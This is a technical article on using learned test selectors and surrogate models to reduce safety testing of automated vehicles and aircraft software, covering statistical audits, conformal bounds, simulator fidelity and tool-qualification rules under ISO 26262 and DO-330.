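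The 1% describes how precisely the method calculated its bound. The true crash rate could be much lower than the bound. In another of their experiments, a random walk with a known answer, the bound was up to 2.5 times the true probability. The true crash rate in the driving experiment is unknown, so the results can't show how close the bound is to it.

The evidence for monotonicity is also limited. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of the first five random numbers while holding the others constant. Those plots look monotone, but they cover a small part of a 15-dimensional space. The simulated car's brakes are also unusually weak, limited to 2 m/s² in the weakest setting, whereas Warner and colleagues put the peak braking of their truck at 7 m/s². The simulated car also has no cameras or neural network, and failures in those components are much less likely to be monotone.

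### Newer methods

Later research has looked for samplers that find more of the dangerous region and for bounds that hold without a large sample. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation. In its experiments, the estimates had a bias below 10% and at most half the variance of the alternatives. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) targets systems with several separate failure modes. It builds on subset simulation, which reaches a very rare failure through a series of less rare events.

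Engineers can guard against missed regions simply by drawing some of the runs from the original distribution, which statisticians call a defensive mixture. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do the equivalent for a pool by selecting some tests uniformly at random. If engineers in the crosswind example drew 1,000 of the 10,000 gusts from ordinary weather, they would have a 74% chance of seeing at least one failure in a gust from the right, and no run could have a weight above 10.

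This protection is weak against very rare failures. If the missed failures occurred once in a million gusts, the 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly pass, and engineers could conclude only that failures outside the known region have a probability below about 0.3%. For failures outside that region, they learn no more than they would from the same number of ordinary random tests, unless they can rely on an assumption such as monotonicity.

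Bounded weights make a valid error bound possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration and uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to derive a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. The inequality accounts for both the largest possible result and the spread of the results seen so far. It does not apply to the one-sided crosswind sampler, whose weights have no upper limit, so it could not produce a misleadingly small error for that sampler.

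Proof can sometimes replace sampling in the regions where failures seem unlikely. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs according to the branches in its code and uses an automated solver to try to prove what happens in each region. It samples the regions where the solver can't find a proof and weights each by its probability. In one of their examples, the solver proves that a safety monitor works on 99.43% of inputs, so DiSE samples only the remaining 0.57%.

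When failures were rare and concentrated in particular regions, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling to certify the same interval. If the solver can't resolve a region, the interval widens but stays valid. The current tool requires independent whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so it is better suited to conventional code around a learned component, such as the rule that triggers emergency braking, than to the neural network itself.

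## Checking whether the model is faithful enough to rely on

A selector or surrogate model helps with safety testing only if its predictions match what the tests would have shown. This involves three questions:

1. Does the model match the simulator on average?
2. Does it match the simulator where its predictions decide something, such as on the tests it skips?
3. Does the simulator match the world?

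A surrogate can score well on held-out tests, which engineers keep out of the training data, and still miss every failure. Suppose a surrogate predicts how far a car stays from a pedestrian in 10,000 braking scenes. A scene fails if the distance is under one metre, and the true distances have a standard deviation of 3 metres. The surrogate is exactly right in 9,990 scenes. In the other ten, which are the only failures, the car passes half a metre from the pedestrian and the surrogate predicts 3.5 metres. Its R², the share of the variation in distance that it accounts for, is 0.999 and its mean error is 3 millimetres, but its failure recall is zero because it predicts none of the ten failures.

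Held-out tests also tend to come from the same batch as the training data. SDC-Scissor's classifiers did worse on a new driver, and SimFusion's classifier had lower recall on scenes from the search it was guiding.

### A near-perfect score with the worst choice

Researchers looking for a new material or a better neural network can list thousands of candidates but don't have the resources to measure them all. They often use a surrogate model to predict each candidate's value, then pick the candidate with the highest prediction. In their August preprint, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) work out when this is safe.

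They prove that a surrogate can have an R² as close to 1 as you like and still pick the worst candidate. In their example, half of the N candidates have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0. The surrogate is right about all of them except one worthless candidate, for which it predicts 1 + β. Then

R² = 1 − 4(1 + β)²/N.

With 10,000 candidates and β = 0.1, R² is 0.9995, but the surrogate picks the worthless candidate because its prediction is the highest. If two candidates have values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 11, R² is −199, but the surrogate still picks the better one. The choice depends only on how the surrogate orders the candidates, so it is within ε of the best in every possible pool exactly when the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose values differ by more than ε.

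Screening more candidates makes the problem worse, because the highest prediction tends to belong to a candidate whose error happens to be large and positive. If the errors average zero and large ones are as rare as in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate for the chosen candidate is at most

2σ√(ln N).

When all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate is at least (1 − 1/e) × σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.4 metres, the expected overestimate is between 0.3 and 1.2 metres for ten candidates and between 0.8 and 2.1 metres for 1,000, even though the surrogate is unbiased.

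Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three collections in which they knew every candidate's true value: 1,152 settings for training one kind of model on diabetes data, 576 settings for training another kind on breast-cancer data, and 15,625 neural network architectures. They trained 432 surrogates, half on representative samples and half only on below-average candidates. They compared R² with an audit score, which measures how often a random new candidate clearly beats the one the surrogate picked from a separate pool. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the value lost by trusting the surrogate's choice.

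| Collection and training data | R² | Audit score, many rounds | Audit score, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, representative | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes, below average | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Breast cancer, representative | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Breast cancer, below average | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Architectures, representative | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Architectures, below average | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

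Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the audit score has an advantage because it samples almost the same thing it is supposed to predict. The weak correlation for R² on the architectures is the more useful result, since an engineer couldn't tell from R² alone that it had stopped being informative. Nobody outside the team can rerun the experiments yet, because the code and data were not public when the preprint appeared.

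### Keeping predictions out of the evidence

Ma and Zhao let a surrogate propose what to try next, and even train on its own predictions, but they require every certified conclusion to rest on true evaluations. They prove that a conclusion reached this way is correct with the stated confidence however bad the surrogate is, though a poor surrogate wastes experiments.

They also show that counting predictions as measurements can lead the program to certify the wrong candidate without running any experiments. In their example, two candidates have true values of 0 and 1, and the surrogate predicts the reverse. In each round, the program adds one prediction per candidate to its data and narrows its confidence intervals as if it had taken a measurement. The intervals soon stop overlapping, which triggers the certification.

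Engineers can easily make the same mistake in testing. In the earlier pool of 10,000 scenarios, the selector skips 8,000, of which ten would fail. If engineers record all 8,000 as passes and apply the usual formula for tests without a failure, they will conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.04%, when it is actually 0.125%. The interval rule of Jodat and colleagues carries this risk because it records accepted predictions as test results.

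### Auditing the selection itself

A conventional audit measures random candidates and finds the share p that the surrogate overestimates by more than some tolerance. This share can greatly understate the risk. If the surrogate picks the best of N candidates, the chance that its choice is one of the overestimated ones can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the chance is 63%. To keep it below 1% with pools of 100 candidates, a conventional audit has to show that p is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 measurements without a bad one.

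A selection-aware audit instead repeats the selection as engineers will use it. They draw a pool of candidates, use the surrogate to choose one, measure only that one, and start again with a new pool. About 300 rounds without a bad choice are enough to support the same 1% claim. Ma and Zhao found two surrogates, built by the same method, that a conventional audit can't distinguish because they overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random breast-cancer settings. With pools of 1,000, however, one never chose a badly overestimated setting and the other always did.

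The number of measurements needed also depends on the claim being checked. In a further experiment with invented data and pools of 100 candidates, about 250 measurements were enough to certify that a chosen candidate would be about as good as predicted. Certifying that the surrogate had rarely missed a clearly better candidate took at least 5,990, because that claim also covers the candidates that nobody chose. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can certify the second claim with far fewer measurements.

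### What carries over to skipped tests

These cases are all about choosing a good design, and none involves driving or pass/fail tests. We can apply them to test selection by treating a test's safety margin as the value the surrogate predicts. An overestimate that crosses the pass limit is then a false "safe", which leads engineers to skip a test that would have failed.

A model that is accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions, and this problem applies fully here. A few errors in the wrong place are enough to cause it, as in the braking example, even when the task isn't to choose a single best option.

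The increase in error with the number of candidates screened applies only partly when engineers skip tests. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 can concentrate rare errors on that choice, but skipping most of a pool can't concentrate them much. If 0.1% of all tests are false "safes" and engineers skip 80% of the pool, the failure rate in the skipped set is 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%. The number of missed failures still grows in proportion to the number of skipped tests. The full effect seen in design problems returns when a decision depends on a few extreme predictions. For example, if a team uses a surrogate to compare 1,000 settings of a lane-keeping controller and releases the one with the lowest predicted risk, that setting will probably be less safe than predicted.

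Surrogates can reduce the number of real evaluations needed to find good designs. Ma and Zhao needed 25 times fewer measurements to find architectures in the top 1% with an audited surrogate than with random picking, or 14 times fewer when they included training and the audit in a campaign for 100 designs. Searching for failures is a similar problem, because engineers run every test that they report as a failure. Showing that no failures remain is a different problem. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying the best item on a fixed list requires measuring every item if the items have nothing in common, and the same difficulty applies to a list of regression tests that must all pass. Real tests do have things in common, since two nearly identical roads usually give the same result, but engineers who rely on that similarity have to justify it, just as they have to justify monotonicity in Deep-PrAE.

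The audit rule also applies here, with a small change. Engineers should run the whole selection process on new scenes, using the same scene generator and cut-off, and then run a random sample of the tests it skips. Sorokin and colleagues did this kind of audit when they checked the scenes that SimFusion had not run in realistic simulation. Ma and Zhao cite a 2026 paper by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari as the closest related work on measuring what a screening step has missed.

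### An exception for calibrated predictions

The rule against predictions in certified conclusions has one exception. Ma and Zhao allow them if engineers first use real results to measure how wrong the predictions are, and widen the bounds to match. Conformal prediction is the main way to do this. For a predicted safety distance, it works as follows:

1. Take n tests with known results that the surrogate did not train on, and calculate how much it overestimated each distance.
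2. Sort the overestimates from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Subtract it from each new prediction to get a lower bound.

On average, the true distance then falls below its bound in at most a fraction α of new tests. Like conformal risk control, this requires the known and new tests to be exchangeable. With α = 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 known results.

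If engineers skip a test only when its lower bound is above the pass limit, every missed failure is a violated bound. In a pool of 10,000 tests, α = 0.1% therefore allows ten missed failures on average. That is 0.125% of the skipped tests if they skip 8,000, but 5% if they skip only 200. The guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not specifically to the tests the selector chooses to skip.

Ma and Zhao compared an ordinary conformal bound with a selection-aware audit, giving each 120 measurements and allowing each an error rate of 20%. On random candidates, the conformal bound failed 12% to 23% of the time, as expected. On candidates that surrogates picked from pools of 100, it failed up to 99% of the time, while the audit's bound failed at most 15% of the time.

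The calibration cases should go through the same selection as the skipped tests. With a fixed cut-off, this means calibrating only on tests with known results that the selector would also have skipped. For more complicated rules, such as picking the top few, Ma and Zhao recommend a method that Jin and Ren published in 2025, provided the tests are exchangeable. Either way, someone has to run tests that the selector would have skipped, so calibration doesn't remove the need for audits. Calibration needs 999 results to support a limit of 0.1%, compared with about 3,000 for a random audit, but the conformal limit holds only on average over many calibration sets, while the audit gives 95% confidence in the limit for the particular set of tests that was skipped.

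Car designers already use conformal bounds to decide which simulations to run. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts pedestrian injuries for a car design in milliseconds, whereas a crash simulation takes hours. Designs whose 95% interval comes close to a safety limit go to full simulation. However, an evolutionary search goes through thousands of designs per run and keeps the ones with good predictions. Ordinary conformal bounds failed for Ma and Zhao in this situation. As a second safeguard, the workflow runs a full simulation of the designs that designers finally select.

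Other safety researchers use conformal prediction for warnings. The method in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a robot's alarm threshold from 25 unsafe movements and met its guaranteed error rate on 500 test movements. With so few examples, the standard calculation can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4%. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) calibrates the predicted chance that a camera-controlled car will stay safe, and uses simulated cars because real recordings contain too few violations. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model with a nearest-neighbour classifier to monitor test flights. A warning system has an easier task than a test selector in one respect, because the outcome of each situation is observed, while skipped tests produce no results.

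### Whether the simulator matches the road

Even a perfect surrogate only reproduces the simulator, which can itself differ from real driving. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this difference. They distinguish false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation.

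Few studies measure how often either happens. Of the 235, 107 compare sensor data or perception, 96 compare driving behaviour, 37 compare vehicle dynamics and 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three make all four comparisons, and only eight report how often the system passed, failed or handed over control. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not combine these measurements into an overall rate of disagreement. They call for new benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

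Simulated sensor data that matches real data is only weak evidence that the simulator gives the right test verdicts. More realistic images may not change how the car drives, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment. A recorded drive can't show whether the verdicts are right either, because the recording doesn't change when the car under test steers differently.

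The clearest measured disagreements in this field are between simulators. In one comparison, fewer than half of the lane-keeping failures found in one simulator recurred in another. Such comparisons show how much a test result can depend on the simulator, but not which simulator is right. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that simulators can also agree and still differ from reality.

Engineers can measure false confidence by repeating a random sample of simulated passes on a test track. By the same formula as for other audits, 300 track tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track. That limit is often much looser than the limit on the selector's errors. If 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track, the 8,000 skipped scenarios contain about 80 failures in addition to the ten that the selector missed, and simulating all 8,000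 would reveal only those ten. In that case, more track tests would improve safety more than a better selector.

Paired runs can also make an estimate of real performance more precise when there are only a few track tests. Sim2Val, a method that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe, does this by using the relationship between simulated and real results, much as prediction-powered active testing uses a surrogate's predictions. Conformal bounds calibrated on paired runs are another option, though they too hold across a set of scenarios and not for each one.

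### When an audit expires

An audit applies only to the trained model and mix of tests it covered. Ma and Zhao trained two cautious surrogates on the breast-cancer collection with the same method and settings. One behaved as promised, and the other did not in 30% of its choices. A retrained selector therefore needs a new audit, even if the training method stays the same.

They also changed the conditions after an audit by gradually adding weak architectures to the pool. The share of guarantees that failed rose slowly. At worst, it was 18% after a small change, 22% after a moderate one and 27% after a large one, against a limit of 20%. A fresh audit of 120 measurements brought it back within the limit in all 48 cases. The theoretical worst-case bound was useless here, because it allowed a failure rate of 100% even after the smallest change.

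In another experiment, the researchers replaced the image collection that defined a good architecture. The surrogate's overall correlation with the true values hardly moved, so it did not reveal that the target had changed. The change was mild, since the old and new rankings were almost the same. A safety-critical component can change far more. For example, artificial snow raised a stop-sign network's miss rate about tenfold. A limit of 20% is also much too loose for safety testing. By the preprint's formula, a limit of 1% would take about 2,400 measurements per audit.

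Monitoring for unusual inputs helps engineers notice a change, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a shift in the data need not change any verdict, and that a dangerous change may not show up in an overall measure of shift. It is safer to link new audits to known changes:

| Change | Why the old audit no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the component | It may fail on different tests | The audit, with results from the new version |
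| Engineers retrain the selector or raise its cut-off | It skips different tests | The audit, on the new skipped set |
| Someone updates the simulator or the test oracle | The same test may get a different verdict | The audit and the comparison with track tests |
| The operating conditions change | The pool lacks the new scenes | The audit, with a separate sample for the new conditions |

Lambertenghi and colleagues hope that engineers will eventually be able to tell which evidence still holds after a change and repeat only the other checks. They propose experiments that compare these targeted checks with full ones and count the wrong verdicts that the targeted checks miss. Without such results, it makes sense to treat every audit as expired after a change.

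### Keeping a selector valid during a campaign

The following procedure puts these results into practice:

1. Freeze the selector and its cut-off for the whole campaign, along with the versions of the component, simulator, test oracle and scene generator. A retrained model may add tests to the list during the campaign but may not remove any.
2. Choose the audit's size and the number of failures it allows before seeing any results. Then run a random sample of the skipped tests.
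3. Log every skip with the test's full description, its score, the cut-off and all version numbers, so that someone can run the test later.
4. Repeat the audit after any change in the table.
5. If an audit fails, run all the remaining skipped tests. Retrain the selector afterwards, and audit it on tests that it has not trained on.

The new training data should include tests that the old selector scored as safe. In the experiment with invented data, surrogates trained mainly on the candidates they scored highest needed 1,800 measurements to pass an audit. Surrogates trained on random candidates needed 600, because random picks also covered the regions that the model had wrongly scored low.

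Falling back to full testing limits the loss from a bad selector. The audited tests belong to the pool anyway, so after a failed audit the team runs 10,000 tests in total, the same as without a selector, and loses only the effort of training it. But failed audits reduce the average saving. The selector in the earlier example would usually fail its audit of 1,500 tests, so it saves about 8% on average, compared with 65% when it passes. It would usually pass the larger audit of 5,800 tests, but that audit leaves less to save, about 18% on average and 22% when it passes. A team whose search program keeps producing new scenes has no complete set of tests to fall back on, so after a failed audit it can claim only what the executed tests show.

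## What certification would require of a tool that removes tests

Even if a team freezes, logs and audits its selector, someone outside the team must still accept the result. For a car sold in Europe, this assessor is a type-approval authority or a technical service working for it. For an aircraft, it is an aviation authority. The assessor has to accept that the executed tests support the safety claims about the component, and that the selector has not hidden failures by leaving tests out. Regulators have written or are drafting rules on the first point. The rules on the second are older and were written with conventional tools such as compilers in mind.

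### Rules for road vehicles in December 2026

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with hazards caused by faults. Part 8 covers confidence in software development tools. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a pedestrian detector works as designed but misses someone in fog. Developers who follow it search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, as well as testing the known ones. A selector trained on known failures is least reliable at finding these unknown scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components and calls for a reasoned safety argument.

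In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. It was not yet in force in December 2026. The UN sent the draft to those countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). The other version, a global technical regulation, is for a second group of countries that includes the United States. Each of them decides how much of it to put into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency.

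The UN rules contain few fixed tests, so manufacturers have to justify their own choice of tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. Under the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must describe how it selected its scenarios and state the method, metrics and targets it used to show reasonable coverage of the operational design domain and its boundaries. Assessors then check the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests.

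Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. But the paragraphs it quotes make coverage a condition of approval, and they don't mention or forbid learned selection. A selector that only looks for likely failures could easily miss this condition, because it may find many failures of the same few kinds, as the surrogate baseline did in the SimFusion experiments.

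Assessors do not yet have a settled practice. Countries received a guidance document on the new rules only in November 2026. In an October paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission includes generating evidence and testing safety cases among the subjects that need more work.

### Where a selector falls in the credibility rules

Regulators already accept some simulation results if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024, has an annex on simulation credibility (EUR-Lex). The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles sets criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex). The new UN rules also require track and road tests to be credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

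*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to assessing credibility and describes the EU's as general and qualitative. It also finds that all five assess a single simulation model, and that nobody has worked out how to extend them to several connected models. Reduced testing depends on a connected chain. One program generates scenes, a selector picks some, a simulator runs them and a test oracle judges them, so even a perfectly credible simulator gives no assurance about the scenes the selector leaves out.

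A surrogate model that supplies test results belongs to the virtual toolchain, so the manufacturer would have to compare its predictions with real runs. A selector that only picks scenes fits better under the rules on scenario selection, though a manufacturer would be wise to document the selector under both sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from June to require manufacturers to state the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

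### Classifying the selector under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 classifies tools by two properties, tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if the developer can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes three levels of tool error detection: TD1 for high confidence that the tool's mistakes will be caught, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always leads to TCL1, while TI2 leads to TCL1 with TD1, TCL2 with TD2, and TCL3 with TD3.

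Suppose a selector gives a low score to a scene in which the car would hit a pedestrian, and the scene never runs. Siemens describes tool impact as covering tools that could fail to detect errors as well as those that introduce them, so the selector is TI2. Its detection level depends on what the team does with the skipped tests:

| What happens after the skip | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
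| Every skipped test runs before release | TD1 | TCL1 |
| A separate test campaign covers the same hazards | TD2 at best | TCL2 |
| The team audits a random sample | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Nobody runs the skipped tests | TD3 | TCL3 |

The third row is strict because an audit seldom catches a particular mistake. If the team audits 1,500 of 8,000 skipped tests, the sample has a 19% chance of including the pedestrian scene. The second row needs a campaign whose designers have not seen the selector's scores. Otherwise, the campaign and the selector may miss the same scenes.

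Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that tools need qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods: showing that the tool has worked well in earlier use, evaluating its supplier's development process, validating the tool itself, or developing it to a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard favours the last two.

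### Classifying the selector under DO-330

DO-330 is the aviation standard for qualifying tools. Its companion DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts tools by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator. Tools that could fail to detect an error fall under Criterion 2 if the developer also uses their output to justify dropping or reducing other verification or development work, and under Criterion 3 otherwise.

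A selector that skips tests that would have failed meets criterion 2, because its scores are the reason for not running those tests. An applicant would struggle to argue for criterion 3 on the grounds that the tool only automates the choice of tests, because the purpose of that choice is to avoid running the rest.

The criterion and the criticality of the software determine the tool qualification level, which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Level A software can cause a catastrophe if it fails, and Level D software can do only minor harm.

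| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool has to do in the project and shows by testing that it does. TQL-4 adds requirements for the tool itself, checks of those requirements, and tests that cover them all.

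This is a surprisingly light burden for a tool that could hide a catastrophic failure, but DO-178C also limits which tests the selector can remove. Developers must test every requirement, and for critical software they must also show that the tests exercise the structure of the code. Qualifying the selector does not waive either obligation. It could therefore remove only tests that are redundant for both purposes, and a low chance of failure does not make a test redundant. If only one test checks that the terrain warning works in a steep descent, that test has to run even if its predicted chance of failure is zero.

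### Why a retrained model fits these schemes badly

Both schemes treat a wrong output as the result of a defect in the tool. A compiler that produces wrong code has a bug, which its supplier can find and fix. But a test selector can work exactly as designed and still skip a test that would have failed, because predictions from past results are sometimes wrong. This is a problem for all four ISO 26262 methods.

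Earlier use of the tool counts toward certification only if the tool and how people use it have stayed much the same. Each retraining creates a new version of the selector, and so does applying it to a new version of the component. A careful development process is evidence that the selector's programmers worked well, but it is little evidence that the training data included cases such as cyclists at dusk. Developing the tool to a safety standard means tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and no one can do that for the weights of a trained network.

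Validation is the most promising method, but it needs a requirement to test the selector against. Nobody knows whether the selector should keep or skip a test until the test has run, so the requirement has to be statistical, for example that no more than 1% of failing tests in a given pool go unrun. Checking this requires auditing the skipped tests, and the audit is no longer valid once the component or the selector changes.

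*WG-114*, a working group's page at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Non-determinism is only a small part of the problem for a test selector, because once engineers have frozen the selector, it usually gives the same test the same score every time. The lack of a specification for the right score is much harder to deal with.

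One way around the problem is to split the tool into a model that scores the tests and conventional software that applies the cut-off, always runs the protected tests, draws the audit sample and logs every skip. Engineers can qualify the conventional software in the usual way, because each of its functions has a correct output, and treat the model's scores as untrusted input. If the model is poor, the protected tests still run and the audit sample is still random. This follows the rule that conclusions should rest on executed tests. The assessor no longer has to decide whether the model is trustworthy, although the split doesn't make the skips safe.

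### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

DO-178C is less useful for neural networks. A single input can exercise nearly every line of a network's code, so structural coverage provides almost no evidence about its behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed the idea of learning assurance, which requires evidence about the training data, the learning process and the resulting model. EASA set this out in a 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. Its *MLEAP Final Report* summarises a two-year research project to find concrete ways to comply.

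EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), an August 2025 presentation to the American aviation authority, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, with its supporting information and use cases due in June 2027.

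Even the finished standard may not settle how to treat a learned selector. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment implemented with machine learning, but a selector is a development tool that is never installed on the aircraft. It fits more naturally under DO-330, which was not written with learned tools in mind. An applicant would have to agree an approach with the authority before starting, which is common in aviation when the rules don't cover a new technique.

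### Three uses with different burdens of proof

How much an assessor should ask for depends on what the team does with the scores.

| Use of the selector | Effect of a wrongly low score | ISO 26262 | DO-330 | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests that will all run | The failure appears later in the campaign | TCL1 | No qualification | That every test ran |
| Skipping tests during development | The failure appears in the final campaign | TCL1 | No qualification | That the final campaign was complete and independent of the scores |
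| Skipping tests in the final evidence | The failure may reach the road or the air | TCL3, or TCL2 with independent tests | TQL-4 or TQL-5 | A limit on missed failures, coverage of the hazards, and a selector that has not changed since its audit |

Using the tool only to order tests needs almost no justification, but if a team stops early to meet a release date, the last row of the table applies. The records should therefore show how many tests ran as well as their order.

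The German carmaker skipped tests of its control unit during development, then ran a complete regression test before release. For learned components, this approach carries a subtler risk. Developers repair the failures that the selected tests reveal, so after several rounds the component may improve on the kinds of scene the selector favours but not on others. The complete test reveals this only if its tests are new to both the developers and the component. Developers also tend to find such problems late, when repairs take the most effort.

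The third use saves the most but needs much more proof. No later test would catch the selector's mistakes, so the team's whole case depends on an argument about tests that nobody ran.

### A safety argument with a place for skipped tests

An assurance case sets out such an argument as a main claim, supporting claims, and evidence for each. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine evidence from tests and from operation in one calculation. The paper does not consider test selection, but its method makes it easy to see where test selection would fit.

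In the example, a network looks for stop signs. The dangerous event is missing a sign without warning that it might be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of this event is at most 0.2% per sign. On a representative set of 100,000 stop-sign images, the network may miss at most 148 without warning.

Kläs and colleagues then add the conditions of real use:

probability of a dangerous miss ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out − p_detect) + p_out.

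Here p_test is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, p_out is the share of uses outside the conditions that the tests represent (such as when a car crosses from Germany into France), and p_detect is the share of misses that a runtime monitor catches. The tests don't measure performance outside their scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. They also allow for wrong labels in the test data by assuming that every wrong label hides a failure.

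The table shows the highest value of p_test that still meets the target as each piece of evidence enters the calculation.

| Evidence included | Limit with perfect labels | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor also catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check also catches half of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% | 0.15% |

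Mislabeling one image in 1,000 uses up half the original target. With tests only, the network is then allowed 63 misses instead of 148. A safety case that ignores label quality can therefore be far too optimistic.

Skipped tests need an allowance for failures as well. Suppose each of the 100,000 tests simulates an approach to a stop sign and takes a lot of compute. A selector runs 20,000 of them and finds 100 misses, which leaves room for 48 among the 80,000 skipped tests. If the team treated skipped tests as Kläs and colleagues treat out-of-scope use, it would have to count all 80,000 as failures and could no longer support the claim. To show with 99.99% confidence that no more than 48 of the skipped tests would fail, the team would have to run about 13,700 of them, chosen at random, without a single failure. It would then run 33,700 tests in total, 66% fewer than the full set.

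But the saving depends on a selector that misses very few failures. If the skipped set contained only ten failures, the audit would find at least one 85% of the time, and the team would then need a larger audit or the full campaign. Combining this bound with the others also lowers the overall confidence, so a strict assessor would ask for slightly more evidence for each bound.

### The weakest claim

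A full argument for reduced testing would need at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The test pool represents the conditions of use | A statistical description of those conditions, fleet data | The description leaves out a condition such as fog |
| The executed tests have the right verdicts | Checks of labels and the test oracle, comparison with track tests | The simulator passes scenes that would fail on the road |
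| The skipped tests contain few failures | A random audit of the frozen selector | The selector or component has changed, or the few failures share a cause |
| Tests of severe hazards run whatever their scores | A protected set from a hazard analysis | Nobody listed the hazard |
| Use outside the tested conditions is rare | Fleet data, expert estimates, location checks | The estimates are too optimistic |
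| A runtime monitor catches enough of the remaining failures | Its detection rate on representative failures | The team measured it on the failures the selector found |

The third claim is the weakest part of the case for reduced testing. Full testing requires all the other claims too, but the third is needed only because of the selector, and its evidence goes out of date with every retraining. Even a fresh audit can miss a few failures that share a cause, so the third claim depends heavily on the protected set in the fourth claim.

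The last claim, about the monitor's detection rate, depends on how the tests were chosen. In the stop-sign example, the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% because the misses come from a representative sample. A selector that picks tests with low network confidence finds misses that a low-confidence monitor catches easily. The misses in the skipped set are more likely to be high-confidence ones that the monitor would not detect. The team would then overestimate the detection rate for the failures where detection matters most. It should measure the rate on failures from randomly chosen tests, or weight the failures from selected tests to correct for the selection.

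Evidence from vehicles in service can later test several of these claims. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report serious occurrences. A collision in a type of scene the selector had scored as safe would be strong evidence against the third claim. But the data arrive after release, so they cannot justify skipping tests of a first version.

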